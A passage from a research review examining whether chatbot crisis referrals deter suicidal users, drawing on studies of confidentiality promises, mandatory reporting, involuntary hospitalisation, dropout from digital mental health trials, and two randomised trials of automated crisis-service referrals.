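Ford and colleagues (1997), in *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, tested this with 562 students at three Californian high schools. Each student heard a randomly assigned recording of an appointment in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or did not mention it. Students then answered an anonymous questionnaire.

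Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, substance use or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none. The promise had a larger effect on whether students said they would return. Of those who heard the complete promise, 72% said they would, compared with 62% of those who heard about the exceptions and 53% of those who heard no promise.

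Mentioning the exceptions therefore lowered the figure by about ten percentage points compared with an unconditional promise. But a doctor who would break a confidence in an emergency cannot honestly make that promise, and can only explain the exceptions or leave them out. Explaining them seems to have done no damage compared with saying nothing. It may have helped, though chance could account for a nine-point gap between groups of that size.

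These students were judging an imaginary doctor in a classroom, and they might have acted differently with a real doctor or while suicidal. Other evidence suggests that the worry does affect where teenagers say they would go. In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of high-school students, 86% of those with a regular source of care said they would see their usual doctor about a physical illness, but only 57% said they would go there with questions about pregnancy, AIDS or substance abuse that they wanted to keep private.

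American therapists must also report suspected child abuse, even when the suspicion comes from what a client said in confidence. For *Effects of Legally Mandated Child-Abuse Reports on the Therapeutic Relationship*, Steinberg, Levine and Doueck (1997) surveyed 907 licensed psychologists, who each described a case and how the report had affected treatment. The quality of the relationship between therapist and client, how explicit the therapist had been, and whether the client was the suspected abuser all helped to predict the outcome.

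*Therapist Reporting of Suspected Child Abuse and Maltreatment* (2001) surveyed 176 professionals in New York who had reported suspected child abuse or maltreatment. It found better outcomes when the therapist and client already had a good relationship, the client had been in treatment longer and the therapist handled the report well. In *Mental health professionals' experiences reporting suspected child abuse and maltreatment* (2000), a survey of 258 New York professionals, about 40% had not told the client that confidentiality had limits.

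Surveys like these cannot show how many clients left therapy because of a report. The therapists described their own conduct from memory, and they knew how the case had ended when they judged how well they had handled it. Clients who stopped coming could not give their own accounts. There was also no comparison group of similar families who had not been reported, some of whom would have left therapy anyway.

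The surveys suggest that a protective step does less damage when the person already trusts whoever takes it. That may be a disadvantage for chatbots. The woman in the invented case had been using hers to plan a household budget, so she had no history of this kind of conversation with it when it gave her the crisis number. But she also had less reason to feel betrayed than a client of two years would.

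A reporting law can also deter people before they reach a therapist. Fred Berlin, a psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins University, studied Maryland's requirement that therapists report adult patients who admit to sexually abusing a child. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned*, he found that offenders avoided treatment because of the criminal penalties. Berlin believed the law led to fewer abused children being identified. If he was right, the law worked against its purpose, and therapists' records would not have shown this because the people it deterred never became patients.

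Duty-to-warn laws may also have driven patients out of care. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the California Supreme Court held in the 1970s that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. Other states adopted versions of the duty at different times. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) used those differences in timing to compare homicide rates and found that homicides rose where states made warnings mandatory. Patients with violent thoughts might have avoided therapy or kept the thoughts to themselves, and therapists might have become reluctant to treat them.

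The result is suggestive, but several steps separate the law from a homicide. Very few homicides involve a patient who would have told a therapist about the plan, so a law that affects only those cases would be unlikely to change a state's homicide rate much. States that adopted the duty may also have differed in other ways that affected crime. Edwards inferred from the deaths that patients had left therapy or stopped confiding in their therapists, but he did not observe them doing so.

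### Involuntary hospitalisation

In Pennsylvania, an emergency doctor who judges that a mentally ill person is a danger to themselves or others can have them held in hospital for up to five days. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studies the first such evaluation of 16,630 adults under 65 in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Doctors hospitalised 78% of them.

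Comparing the people doctors hospitalised with those they released would be misleading, because doctors, like chatbots, single out the people who seem to be in most danger. Emanuel and colleagues avoided this problem by using differences between doctors. Patients generally saw whichever doctor was free, and doctors' hospitalisation rates ranged from 64% at the 5th percentile to 93% at the 95th.

Suppose 1,000 patients see lenient doctors, who hospitalise 640 of them, and another 1,000 similar patients see strict doctors, who hospitalise 930. Some patients are so obviously in danger that any doctor would hospitalise them. Others are so obviously safe that any doctor would send them home. Which doctor they see makes no difference to either kind of patient, so they cannot explain a difference in deaths between the two groups. Only the 290 patients whom a strict doctor would hospitalise and a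 lenient one would release can explain it. If three more people die in the strict doctors' group, the estimate is

3 extra deaths ÷ 290 extra hospitalisations ≈ 1 percentage point

Emanuel and colleagues found that hospitalisation raised borderline patients' probability of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. It raised their probability of a violent crime charge by 2.6 points, from 3.3%. An estimated 43% of the sample were borderline patients.

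The calculation depends on the assumptions that a strict doctor would generally hospitalise anyone a lenient doctor would, and that the choice of doctor affects patients only through the decision to hospitalise. Both are reasonable here. For example, doctors who hospitalised more men also hospitalised more women, and a different team treated patients once they reached the ward. Patients' recorded characteristics did not predict which doctor they saw.

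The study doesn't measure the effect of hospitalisation on people whom every doctor would detain, and it might save many of their lives. The county hospitalised an unusually high share of patients, perhaps partly because of a shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012, so its borderline patients may have been in less danger than those elsewhere. The deaths include accidental overdoses, which may have different causes from suicides. Emanuel and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

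As far as the researchers could tell, hospitalisation did not meaningfully change whether patients used outpatient mental health services or took their prescribed medication, so the study does not support the idea that detention frightened people away from treatment. But patients earned less and were less likely to have a job, and more of those who had not recently used a homeless shelter began to use one. The harm seems to have come at least partly from disruption to people's lives, and an evaluation that looked only for people leaving care would have missed it.

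When doctors released patients instead of detaining them, they nearly always referred them to voluntary outpatient services. For borderline patients, then, a referral led to fewer deaths than detention did. The study did not compare referrals with longer conversations, but it does suggest that chatbot operators should be careful about escalating from a referral to something the user cannot refuse, at least when the danger is uncertain.

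### Hiding suicidal thoughts

Attendance records would not reveal patients who kept their appointments but stopped being honest. For *Investigating the Impact of Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization on Youth and Young Adult Trust and Help-Seeking*, Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed young people who had been hospitalised involuntarily. Many described losing trust in clinicians, and some later hid suicidal thoughts from them to avoid being hospitalised again. Interviews can uncover such concealment, which leaves little trace in medical records. However, interviews with volunteers cannot show how common it is, and people with bad experiences may have been keener to talk.

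Emanuel and colleagues cite a related finding that patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide afterwards. This could mean that coercion did harm, or that the most desperate patients resisted most and so experienced the most coercion.

People often conceal things because of what they expect to happen if they speak up. A teenager may expect a doctor to tell her mother. A former patient may expect another week on a locked ward, and some people who see a crisis number fear that calling it will bring the police. These fears can keep someone quiet even when the feared consequence is unlikely or impossible. A chatbot that gives a hotline number has not reported anyone, but the user may not know that.

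Suppose that 1,000 teenagers who use a chatbot are suicidal, and 600 of them say so. The operator then announces that it will alert parents, and only 450 say so. The operator would record a 25% fall in suicidal disclosures, and its annual count of crisis referrals under California's new law would probably fall too. But all 1,000 teenagers would still be suicidal, and the number whom the chatbot had no chance of helping would have risen from 400 to 550. Alerts might still be worthwhile if parents acted on them and saved enough of the 450.

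Researchers could detect this by asking in a way that carries no consequences. The trial of depressed adolescents offers some support, as its investigators reported that young people seemed more likely to indicate serious suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire they filled in themselves than in an interview with a clinician. Spielmans and colleagues describe an analysis of the antidepressant paroxetine in which 3.4% of young patients on the drug had suicide-related events, against 0.9% on placebo. Yet the suicide questions on the trials' depression scales, which clinicians scored, showed no difference between the groups. Patients may have concealed their thoughts, but the questions were also crude and the raters may have had little training. Whatever the cause, an evaluation that relied on what users told the chatbot after a redirection could miss harm in the same way.

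### Asking about suicide

Fears that a protective measure will cause harm can also be mistaken. Many people once worried that asking teenagers about suicide would put the idea into their heads, which was a reason not to screen for it in schools. *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (Gould et al., 2005) reports an experiment on this with high-school students in New York State. Students were randomly assigned a survey with or without questions about suicide, and both groups were questioned two days later. Those who had already answered the suicide questions were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. This held even for students with symptoms of depression or a past suicide attempt, who seemed the most likely to be upset.

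DeCou and Schumann (2018), in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, pooled studies that asked participants about suicide and found no significant harm on average. This evidence is better than that on reporting laws or the antidepressant warning, because researchers could randomly assign people to be asked and measure the feared outcome directly.

The research on asking teenagers about suicide has gaps. An average can hide serious harm to a few people, and people who agree to take part may be less easily upset than those who decline. The researchers mainly measured distress and suicidal thoughts, so a participant who became more guarded about the subject could have appeared well. Still, the plausible theory that asking would make teenagers suicidal turned out to be wrong, and schools that acted on it would have missed students who needed help.

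Developers could repeat that mistake with redirection. The theory that being given a crisis number makes people feel rejected is also plausible, and a company that stopped giving the number because of it might deprive users of a service that would have helped them.

### How closely these cases resemble a chatbot referral

Unlike asking students about suicide, the other measures took something away from people or threatened to. After the antidepressant warning, some young people went without a treatment. Reporting laws removed clients' privacy, and detention deprived people of their liberty and sometimes their income. This difference probably explains the different outcomes better than whether the subject is upsetting, since all of these measures involve upsetting subjects.

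A chatbot's crisis response can fall on either side of that line, depending on what accompanies the phone number.

| What the chatbot does | Closest earlier case | An important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about suicidal thoughts and keeps talking | Survey questions about suicide | A survey has an end, while a long chat may become unsafe |
| Gives a crisis number and keeps talking | Release from the emergency department with a referral | The patient has already seen a doctor in person |
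| Gives a crisis number and closes the topic | Loss of treatment after the antidepressant warning | General-purpose chatbots have much less evidence of benefit than antidepressants |
| Alerts a parent | A therapist's report of suspected child abuse | The alert goes to the family and not to the authorities |
| Sends emergency services | Involuntary hospitalisation | The chatbot cannot examine the person first |

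None of these cases is an exact match. The antidepressant warning reached the public through newspapers and television as well as doctors, so it could deter people who had never had a prescription. A redirection reaches one user at a time, just after that user has disclosed something painful, so it may feel more personal than a label on a box, but it affects far fewer people who were in no danger.

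How much a person loses by leaving also depends on what they leave. A teenager who gives up an effective treatment loses more than one who closes a chat that was making her feel worse. If someone has told only a chatbot how much danger they are in, that chat may be the only place where anyone could learn of it.

If removing support causes the harm, whether the conversation continues should matter more than how the referral is worded. A developer could test this by giving every user in a trial the same crisis number in the same words, and randomly assigning half of them to a chatbot that also offers to keep talking. If the hypothesis is right, more people in the group without the offer would give up on all help or start hiding their thoughts. If the two groups fared equally well, the comparison with lost treatment would be a poor guide to the effects of redirection.

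## How many people drop out of digital mental health trials, and who are they?

People often abandon digital mental health programmes, so a trial comparing two ways of giving a crisis number would lose participants whatever the chatbot wrote. To measure how many departures a redirection adds, an evaluator must first know how many to expect without one. Researchers have measured dropout for more than twenty years, mostly in trials of self-help websites and apps, and the rates they report range from almost 0% to almost 100%.

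### Dropout and non-use

In any trial of an online health programme, a substantial proportion of people stop using the programme (non-use) or stop answering the researchers (dropout). Eysenbach (2005) named this pattern in *The Law of Attrition* and proposed plotting a separate curve for each. Eysenbach suspected that dropout usually follows non-use, since people who lose interest in a programme soon lose interest in questions about it. In *The Law of Attrition Revisited*, Christensen and Mackinnon (2006) counted the distinction between dropout and non-use among the three major conceptual advances in Eysenbach's paper.

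The shape of a dropout curve can suggest why people leave. If a programme loses half its remaining users after every module, that suggests a steady loss of interest. If most people leave at once and the rest stay for months, the programme probably attracted many people it did not suit. A redirection that drove people away should cause a sudden extra fall just after the chatbot gives the number. But some people may stop then because they have just disclosed something frightening, so even a sharp fall would need a comparison.

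People stay with a programme far longer in a trial than outside one. Eysenbach reports that 41 of 182 trial participants (22.5%) completed all five modules of MoodGYM, an online programme for depression, compared with 97 of the 19,607 people (0.5%) who used the website outside the trial. Research assistants contacted the trial participants but not the other users, many of whom were probably only looking. Completion was similarly low for an online panic disorder programme, with 12 of 1,161 users (1.0%) completing all 12 weeks.

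Those figures are old, but newer ones for ordinary use are not much better. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, a 2026 article, cites attrition of up to 96% from digital programmes without human guidance. That figure is second-hand and a maximum, so it is a poor guide to typical attrition. Still, a chatbot company's records resemble those of the open MoodGYM website more than those of the trial, because nobody phones users who stop using the chatbot.

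### Typical dropout rates

*Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest recent estimate, pooling 169 randomised trials with 41,807 participants. By the end of treatment, after about six weeks on average, 28.0% of people in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups had dropped out.

*Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found a dropout rate of 21.8% across the chatbot groups of 41 trials. The rate was 18.1% in trials of up to eight weeks and 26.6% in longer ones. In the longer trials, about a third of people dropped out when the chatbot worked alone, compared with about a fifth when a human also gave support. Most of these chatbots followed fixed rules and could not hold open-ended conversations as ChatGPT or Claude can.

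Trials of newer chatbots have the same problem. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a 2026 trial that included ChatGPT, lists high attrition as its first limitation, and its researchers had to recruit a second time. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, a 2025 review, reports that dropout differed between the groups by 34% in one trial and 24% in another. Differences that large could distort either trial's results.

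*The Effectiveness of Fully Automated Digital Interventions in Promoting Mental Well-Being* (Groot, MacLellan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 19 studies in the general population and found dropout rates from 0% to 85%, with a mean of 37%. Two of the studies tested the same website, Noibene, on Italian students. Nobody dropped out of one, a controlled trial with 24 participants, but 119 of 178 participants (66.9%) dropped out of the other, which had no control group and no set schedule. The way researchers run a study evidently affects dropout at least as much as the programme does.

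*Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a 2026 review of 23 studies in non-Western settings, found a median loss to follow-up of 18.4% (range 5.3% to 87%). It uses "dropout" to mean not finishing the programme, which others would call non-use, so its dropout rate is not comparable with those in the other reviews.

Dropout is also common outside digital treatment. *Participant and trial characteristics reported in predictive analyses of trial attrition* cites an analysis of 54 depression trials in which 17.5% of people left the treatment and 19.9% left the study.

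Published dropout rates may be too low. Eysenbach wrote that researchers tend to gloss over high dropout or leave such studies unpublished because they regard them as failures. Consistent with this, Jabir and colleagues found that small studies with high dropout seemed to be missing from the literature on shorter chatbot trials.

### Two trials for people with suicidal thoughts

Most of these studies recruited people who were stressed, anxious or moderately depressed. Two trials tested nearly the same six-module self-help programme on people with suicidal thoughts, and their dropout rates were very different. *Effectiveness of Online Self-Help for Suicidal Thoughts* (van Spijker, van Straten and Kerkhof, 2014) reports the Dutch trial, and *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking* (van Spijker, Werner-Seidler and colleagues, 2018) reports the Australian one.

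| | Dutch trial | Australian trial |
|---|---|---|
| People randomly assigned | 236 | 418 |
| Severity | Mild to moderate suicidal thoughts, no severe depression | Any severity, but no suicide attempt in the past month |
| Identity | Participants had to name themselves and their doctor | Participants could stay anonymous |
| Control group | Waiting list, with a short information website | A programme about healthy living |
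| Dropout at six weeks | 8.9% | 45.9% |
| Dropout at 12 months | No comparison at 12 months | 66.3% |
| Treatment group who never started | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Treatment group who reached three modules | 56.0% completed at least three | 44.4% opened at least three |

The Australian researchers say dropout differed because the Dutch trial had excluded people with severe symptoms and had involved participants' own doctors in monitoring.

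Severity probably explains only part of it. The Australian team estimated that the Dutch rules would have excluded half of their participants. Suppose the other half had dropped out at the Dutch rate of 8.9%. To produce the overall figure, the more severe half would have needed a dropout rate of nearly 83%:

(8.9% + 82.9%) ÷ 2 = 45.9%

In that case the leavers would have been far more depressed at the start than the stayers, but the published test result implies they were only about 0.3 standard deviations more depressed. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen leaver would be more depressed than a randomly chosen stayer about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

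The Dutch trial's safety calls are a more convincing explanation for its lower dropout. When participants failed to return a questionnaire, a psychologist rang them, and if the psychologist could not reach them, the team contacted their doctor. The Dutch researchers thought these calls had kept dropout down. The figures for non-use support this view, since Dutch participants were more likely than Australians never to open the programme, yet far less likely to drop out of the study. The Dutch trial also contradicts Eysenbach's suspicion that dropout follows non-use, because it suggests that persistent follow-up can keep people answering questions about a programme they have never tried.

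Following people up this closely can deter some from joining. Of the eligible people who declined to join the Dutch trial, 61.9% considered anonymity important, compared with 39.8% of those who joined. Decliners were also less likely to be receiving care already. By requiring names, the researchers got nearly complete data on a group that left out many of the most private and least supported people. A chatbot developer would also have to choose between complete follow-up and including such people, since many people confide in a chatbot because it does not know who they are.

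In both trials, the people who dropped out were worse off at the start, though the Dutch evidence for this is weak. The 21 Dutch dropouts averaged 16.95 on a 20-point hopelessness scale, compared with 14.23 for those who stayed. This difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers found no significant difference in the many other characteristics they compared. The Australian dropouts were more depressed, anxious and disabled than those who stayed, reported more suicidal behaviour, and felt less sense of belonging.

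Neither trial lost noticeably more people from the treatment group than from the control group, so there is no sign that the programme itself drove people away. In the Australian trial, the safety procedure redirected participants in both groups who scored above a cut-off, through an alert telling them to contact a telephone crisis service. If these alerts made people leave, they would have raised dropout in both groups, so comparing the groups cannot show whether that happened.

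### When the treatment group loses more people

In other trials, the group that received the programme lost many more people than the group that did not. *Complaint-Directed Mini-Interventions for Depressive Complaints* (Lokman, Leone and colleagues, 2017) tested short online courses on stress, sleep and worry with 329 Dutch adults. After three months, 41.2% of the treatment group had dropped out, compared with 14.6% of the waiting-list group.

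The courses did not necessarily put people off. People on the waiting list had a reason to stay at first, because they received their course only after completing the three-month questionnaire. Between the third and sixth months, when they had the course, their group lost another 58 people, while the treatment group lost 29. By the end, the dropout rates were 50.0% in the waiting-list group and 58.8% in the treatment group, a difference that chance could explain.

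Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, found a similar imbalance in dropout. They gave people in Hong Kong ten short conversations with a rule-based chatbot on subjects such as anger, stress and loneliness. By the last follow-up, the chatbot group had lost 27% of its participants (from 140 to 102) and the waiting-list group had lost 9% (from 145 to 132). Twelve people in the chatbot group broke off their first conversation and never started another. Nobody knows why people left, because the researchers did not conduct an exit survey.

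Across the trials that Jabir and colleagues pooled, the odds of dropping out were 1.28 times as high in the chatbot groups as in the control groups. If 20% of a control group left, about 24% of the chatbot group would. In the shorter trials, the odds were 1.52 times as high when the control group was on a waiting list, but about equal (a ratio of 0.96) when it received some other material or treatment. Much of the excess may therefore arise because people on waiting lists stay for their turn.

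Therapy groups can lose more people than control groups even when the controls are not on a waiting list. In *Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Adults with Mild to Moderate Depression*, the control group received an online health programme, and 97% of that group supplied complete depression scores after treatment, compared with 76% of the therapy group. Therapy exercises take more effort than reading about health, and people who fall behind may feel awkward answering a questionnaire about their progress.

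Sometimes more people drop out of the control group than the treatment group. In *Efficacy of Three Low-Intensity, Internet-Based Psychological Interventions for the Treatment of Depression*, 63% of the usual-care group dropped out, compared with between 24% and 45% of the groups using the three online programmes. Which group has more missing data can also change over time. *The Clinical Effectiveness of Web-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy With Face-to-Face Therapist Support* had data from 71% of the treatment group and 87% of the delayed-treatment group just after treatment. Six months later, it had data from 81% of the treatment group and 63% of the delayed-treatment group.

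Comparing redirection with a longer supportive conversation would avoid the waiting-list problem, since neither group would be waiting. But the supportive conversation would take more effort, and some people would leave because they were tired of typing. Redirection could then appear to keep more people simply because it was shorter. The researchers would need to offer both groups the same payments and reminders, and follow them up at the same times.

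### Are the people who leave more unwell?

In the Hong Kong chatbot trial, people missing at the last follow-up had started with more severe symptoms than those who stayed. They had averaged 9.57 on a 27-point depression questionnaire, compared with 7.03 for those who stayed. On a 21-point anxiety questionnaire, the averages were 11.22, which counts as moderate anxiety, and 7.33, which counts as mild. Lokman and colleagues found a smaller difference of 1.2 points on the same anxiety scale. In *Internet-Based Motivation Program for Women With Eating Disorders*, 91 of 179 women (50.8%) dropped out, and those with higher depression scores were more likely to do so.

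Other studies did not find this. *Exploring dropout in internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia*, a 2025 study of 233 patients, found that no characteristic measured at the start, including depression and anxiety, predicted dropout. In *Predictors of Dropout in a Digital Intervention*, a study of people with chronic back pain, education and age predicted dropout but depression severity did not. In the trial that used the online health programme as a control, people in the therapy group with more severe depression were, if anything, slightly less likely to drop out.

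Reviews have not found a consistent pattern either. Jabir and colleagues concluded that no personal characteristic reliably predicted dropout from chatbot trials. People with more severe symptoms were more likely to drop out in two of the six shorter trials that examined this and in none of the six longer ones. *Acceptability of Computerized Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Adults*, which summarises earlier reviews, reports mixed findings on sex and age.

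Some of these studies may have missed an association because they excluded the most unwell people. If everyone in a trial has mild or moderate symptoms, severity varies too little to predict much. The Australian trial set no upper limit on suicidal thoughts or depression, and the people who dropped out were worse off on five measures. It is only one trial, but its participants are the most similar to the people a chatbot redirects, so an evaluator should assume that the missing users may be more unwell until the data show otherwise.

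A group can appear to recover when its most unwell members leave. Suppose half of a group of 100 people have a depression score of 6 and half have a score of 14, for an average of 10. Nobody's condition changes, but 5 of the milder half and 25 of the more severe half stop answering. The average among the remaining 70 people is 8.9. A company that surveyed only its remaining users would wrongly report an improvement.

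### Safety rules that remove participants

Researchers exclude many suicidal people before a trial starts, so these people are never counted as dropouts. Braghetta, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting the wellbeing of the whole person*, tested an online group programme for depression in São Paulo. They excluded anyone with severe symptoms or any sign of suicidal thoughts on the screening questionnaire, and referred them to professionals. Lokman and colleagues at first excluded applicants who reported even the mildest suicidal thoughts, then relaxed the rule because it was too strict. The Dutch trial for suicidal people excluded 562 of the 1,268 people who completed its screening, mostly for severe depression.

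Researchers have good reason to exclude people in acute danger, since they cannot treat them through a website and do not want a self-help course to take the place of urgent care. Trials therefore provide the least evidence about the people in greatest danger, and the 28% dropout rate from app trials may be a poor guide to how suicidal users would behave.

Some trials also withhold treatment from people who become suicidal after joining. In the trial of short online courses, ten participants reported suicidal thoughts or plans after three months. Eight of them were on the waiting list, and because of their answers they did not receive the course. The researchers advised them to contact their doctor or 113Online, a Dutch suicide prevention service. Anyone who knew this rule would have had a reason to conceal suicidal thoughts.

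*Effectiveness of the Wellness Together Canada Portal* (Basnet and Chaiton, 2024) is the protocol for a 26-week trial of a government-funded mental health website in 2,000 adults. The researchers planned to exclude people at risk of suicide, then check participants every four weeks and withdraw anyone who had developed suicidal thoughts. Participants who did not want to use the website could stay in the study.

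This could hide serious harm. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 people offered the website developed suicidal thoughts, compared with 15 of the 1,000 in the control group. The researchers would withdraw all 45, so a comparison of those who remained at 26 weeks would show no suicidal people in either group. Readers would learn that twice as many people had become suicidal in the website group only if the researchers reported withdrawals by group and gave the reasons. Researchers also don't need to withdraw people from follow-up to keep them safe. They can stop offering someone the programme, help them find urgent care, and still ask a month later how they are.

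The Australian trial admitted severely suicidal people, but its safety procedure kept many of them from starting. To take part anonymously, people had to contact the Suicide Call Back Service, a telephone counselling line, for an identification code. Of the 995 people who consented, 549 (55%) never got one. Some waited on hold and gave up after several attempts. Others did not want to contact the service, some because of bad experiences with helplines.

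The published dropout rate excludes these 549 people because it covers only those the researchers had randomly assigned. Nearly three times as many people left at this earlier stage as in the following six weeks, when 192 dropped out. Counting from consent, the trial had six-week data on only 226 of 995 people (23%). Some of the 549 would have lost interest anyway, and the trial had no group that could join without calling, so nobody can say how many the requirement deterred. But the Australian researchers concluded that compulsory contact with a crisis service had been a barrier, and warned that it could deter people from such programmes elsewhere.

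### Interpreting an exit rate

Suppose a company found that 30% of users stopped using its chatbot within six weeks of a redirection. That rate would be close to the average for app trials, much lower than the rate for the open MoodGYM website, and much higher than the rate in the Dutch trial. A critic and a defender of the company could therefore each cite a published figure that supported their view.

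All three would be poor comparisons. Trial participants, unlike chatbot users, have agreed to take part in a study, and they often receive reminders or money. Most published rates also cover weeks or months, while a redirection may make someone close the window within a minute. The company would still need to randomise users into two groups and follow both over the same period.

People also leave studies for reasons other than giving up on help. Of the 21 people who left the Dutch trial, three had recovered, two had gone into a psychiatric hospital, four lacked time, three did not find the programme useful and one had joined another study. The other eight gave no reason.

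Badesha, Wilde and Dawson (2022) recruited 11 British teenagers to try a therapy app, and six left (*Mental health mobile application self‐help for adolescents exhibiting psychological distress*). One was a 14-year-old girl whose mental health service had referred her to crisis care. Another was a 16-year-old who found that taking part during her exams added to her stress and looked for therapy elsewhere. Both counted as dropouts, although they were moving towards more help when they left.

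## What do people do after they are referred to a crisis service?

When a redirection succeeds, people leave for better help elsewhere, as those two teenagers did. Two randomised trials have tested what people do after an automated system refers them to a crisis service. Asking people about their doubts seemed to increase their use of such services in one trial but not in the other. Neither trial involved a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude. Research on those chatbots relies on small groups of users describing what they remember.

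### The Koko trial

Koko is an anonymous app where users post about something stressful and other users suggest more hopeful ways of seeing it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) used the app to test a barrier-reduction intervention, a short exchange that asks users why they would not use a crisis service and responds to the reason they give.

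Over six weeks in the summer of 2017, 39,450 people joined Koko, and the app randomly assigned each of them to one of two versions. Software checked every post for signs of serious, imminent physical harm and passed uncertain cases to three trained moderators. It flagged 1,580 people, 4.0% of one group and 4.1% of the other.

The app's automated guide, KokoBot, showed all flagged users a list of crisis services. The 805 people in the control group then carried on using the app. The 775 in the other group first had to say how likely they were to try the services. Anyone who answered "very likely" also carried on, while the rest saw a menu of common reasons for not using a crisis service. Each reason led to a few sentences of sympathy and information. For example, a user who feared a visit from the police could read that fewer than 1% of calls lead to one.

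Five hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Only 652 people (41.3%) answered. Among them, 48.9% of the barrier-reduction group said they had, compared with 39.8% of the control group. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in fifty. If none of the people who did not answer had used a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%.

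The 928 people who never answered could easily change the result, depending on what they did. They were slightly more likely than the others to be at high risk (50.6% against 45.8%), though this difference could be due to chance.

People's stated intentions only roughly predicted what they later reported doing. In the barrier-reduction group, 21.8% of those who answered the follow-up had said they were very likely to use a service, and 69.0% of them reported using one. But 43.3% of those who had said they were not likely to use a service also reported using one. An evaluator who treated "not likely" as a final refusal would have overlooked many people who apparently went on to get help.

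There is some reason to doubt these reports. About a third of the flagged users told KokoBot that they were not in crisis, either because the software had made a mistake or because they had been writing about someone else. At follow-up, 40.7% of those who had reported a mistake said they had used a crisis service, about the same as the rate for everyone. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these people had been in crisis and concealed it. But some may have opened a link out of curiosity, or said yes to please the bot. The question was whether they had "tried" any of the resources, which could mean anything from glancing at a website to spending an hour on the phone. For more than 40% of the people who reported using a service, the service is recorded as unknown.

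The barrier-reduction group may also have felt more pressure to say yes, because KokoBot had already pressed them on the subject. Morris co-founded Koko, which sells safety services to social networks, so he had a stake in the result.

If the intervention worked, it is unclear which part was responsible. Neither the reasons people chose nor the number they explored predicted whether they used a service, although the subgroups were too small to be conclusive. Being asked "how likely are you?" may itself have prompted people to reconsider. The control group did not have to answer that question, so the trial cannot separate its effect from that of the information.

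Both groups saw the same list of services and could keep using the app. The trial therefore compares two kinds of redirection and has no group without redirection, so it cannot show whether the list itself made anyone leave. It also provides no evidence about a chatbot that gives a phone number and closes the topic. The follow-up did not measure whether people felt better or worse.

### The Dutch helpline trial

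A Dutch team later tried a similar approach but measured clicks rather than relying on people's reports. The helpline organisation 113 Suicide Prevention offers an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 3,800 people complete it each month and around 70% of them have severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited 1,222 test-takers with severe suicidal thoughts who had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline. Everyone had to choose a reason for their reluctance from a list. The 612 people in the control group then read the website's usual general advice. The 610 people in the intervention group read a message that addressed their particular reason, with quotations from a person who had sought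 help and from two counsellors. Both groups could then choose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline".

Of those who finished, 33.1% of the intervention group and 35.7% of the control group chose the helpline, so the tailored messages produced no more clicks than the general advice. The team planned the trial to detect a rise like the one in the Koko trial, from 39% to 49%. The true effect among finishers could plausibly lie between a fall of nine percentage points and a rise of four, so a ten-point gain is unlikely.

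The tailored messages increased people's stated likelihood of contacting the helpline. The intervention group rated it at 2.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.55 for the control group. More of them may have called later. But measuring only intentions would have made the messages look successful, even though they had not changed the only action anyone observed.

This could explain why the two trials disagree, since the Koko result also depends on what people said. The trials might also disagree because only one group in the Koko trial had to think about why they might not use a crisis service, while both groups did in the Dutch trial. If thinking about this is what helps, the Dutch control group benefited too. In the Dutch trial, 266 of the 1,222 participants (about 22%) finished and clicked through to the helpline. That is more than twice the usual rate, even though the trial had excluded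 the people who were keenest to call. But the rate could have been higher because participants had volunteered to help improve the test, or because they had to choose one of two buttons to finish.

### Did the tailored message make people leave?

The Dutch trial is unusual because it counted the people who left an online crisis intervention within minutes. 450 people (36.8%) closed the page before the end. The trial's protocol, by Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2023), had allowed for about 10% to leave early.

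More people left the intervention group than the control group:

| | Assigned | Finished | Left early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored message | 610 | 369 (60.5%) | 241 (39.5%) |
| General advice | 612 | 403 (65.8%) | 209 (34.2%) |

The difference in completion is 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 10.8 points. If the two versions were equally likely to make people leave, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time, which is the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The evidence is weaker still because the comparison was not one of the trial's planned outcomes. The result is too uncertain to rely on, but it is a reason to look for the same pattern in other trials.

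If the difference is real, the tailored message caused one extra person to leave for about every 19 who received it, most likely because it was longer. People may also have disliked getting pushback after explaining why they did not want to call. Among those who finished, 28.5% of the intervention group were men, compared with 34.5% of the control group. Random assignment should have made these shares similar at the start, so the tailored message may have been especially likely to make men leave. The researchers had particularly hoped to reach men, who are more likely than women to die by suicide but less likely to use the helpline's chat service.

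The researchers don't know what the 450 people did after leaving. Some may have closed the page and called the helpline, but it is anonymous, so the researchers could not match its callers with the people who had left.

### Why people do not call

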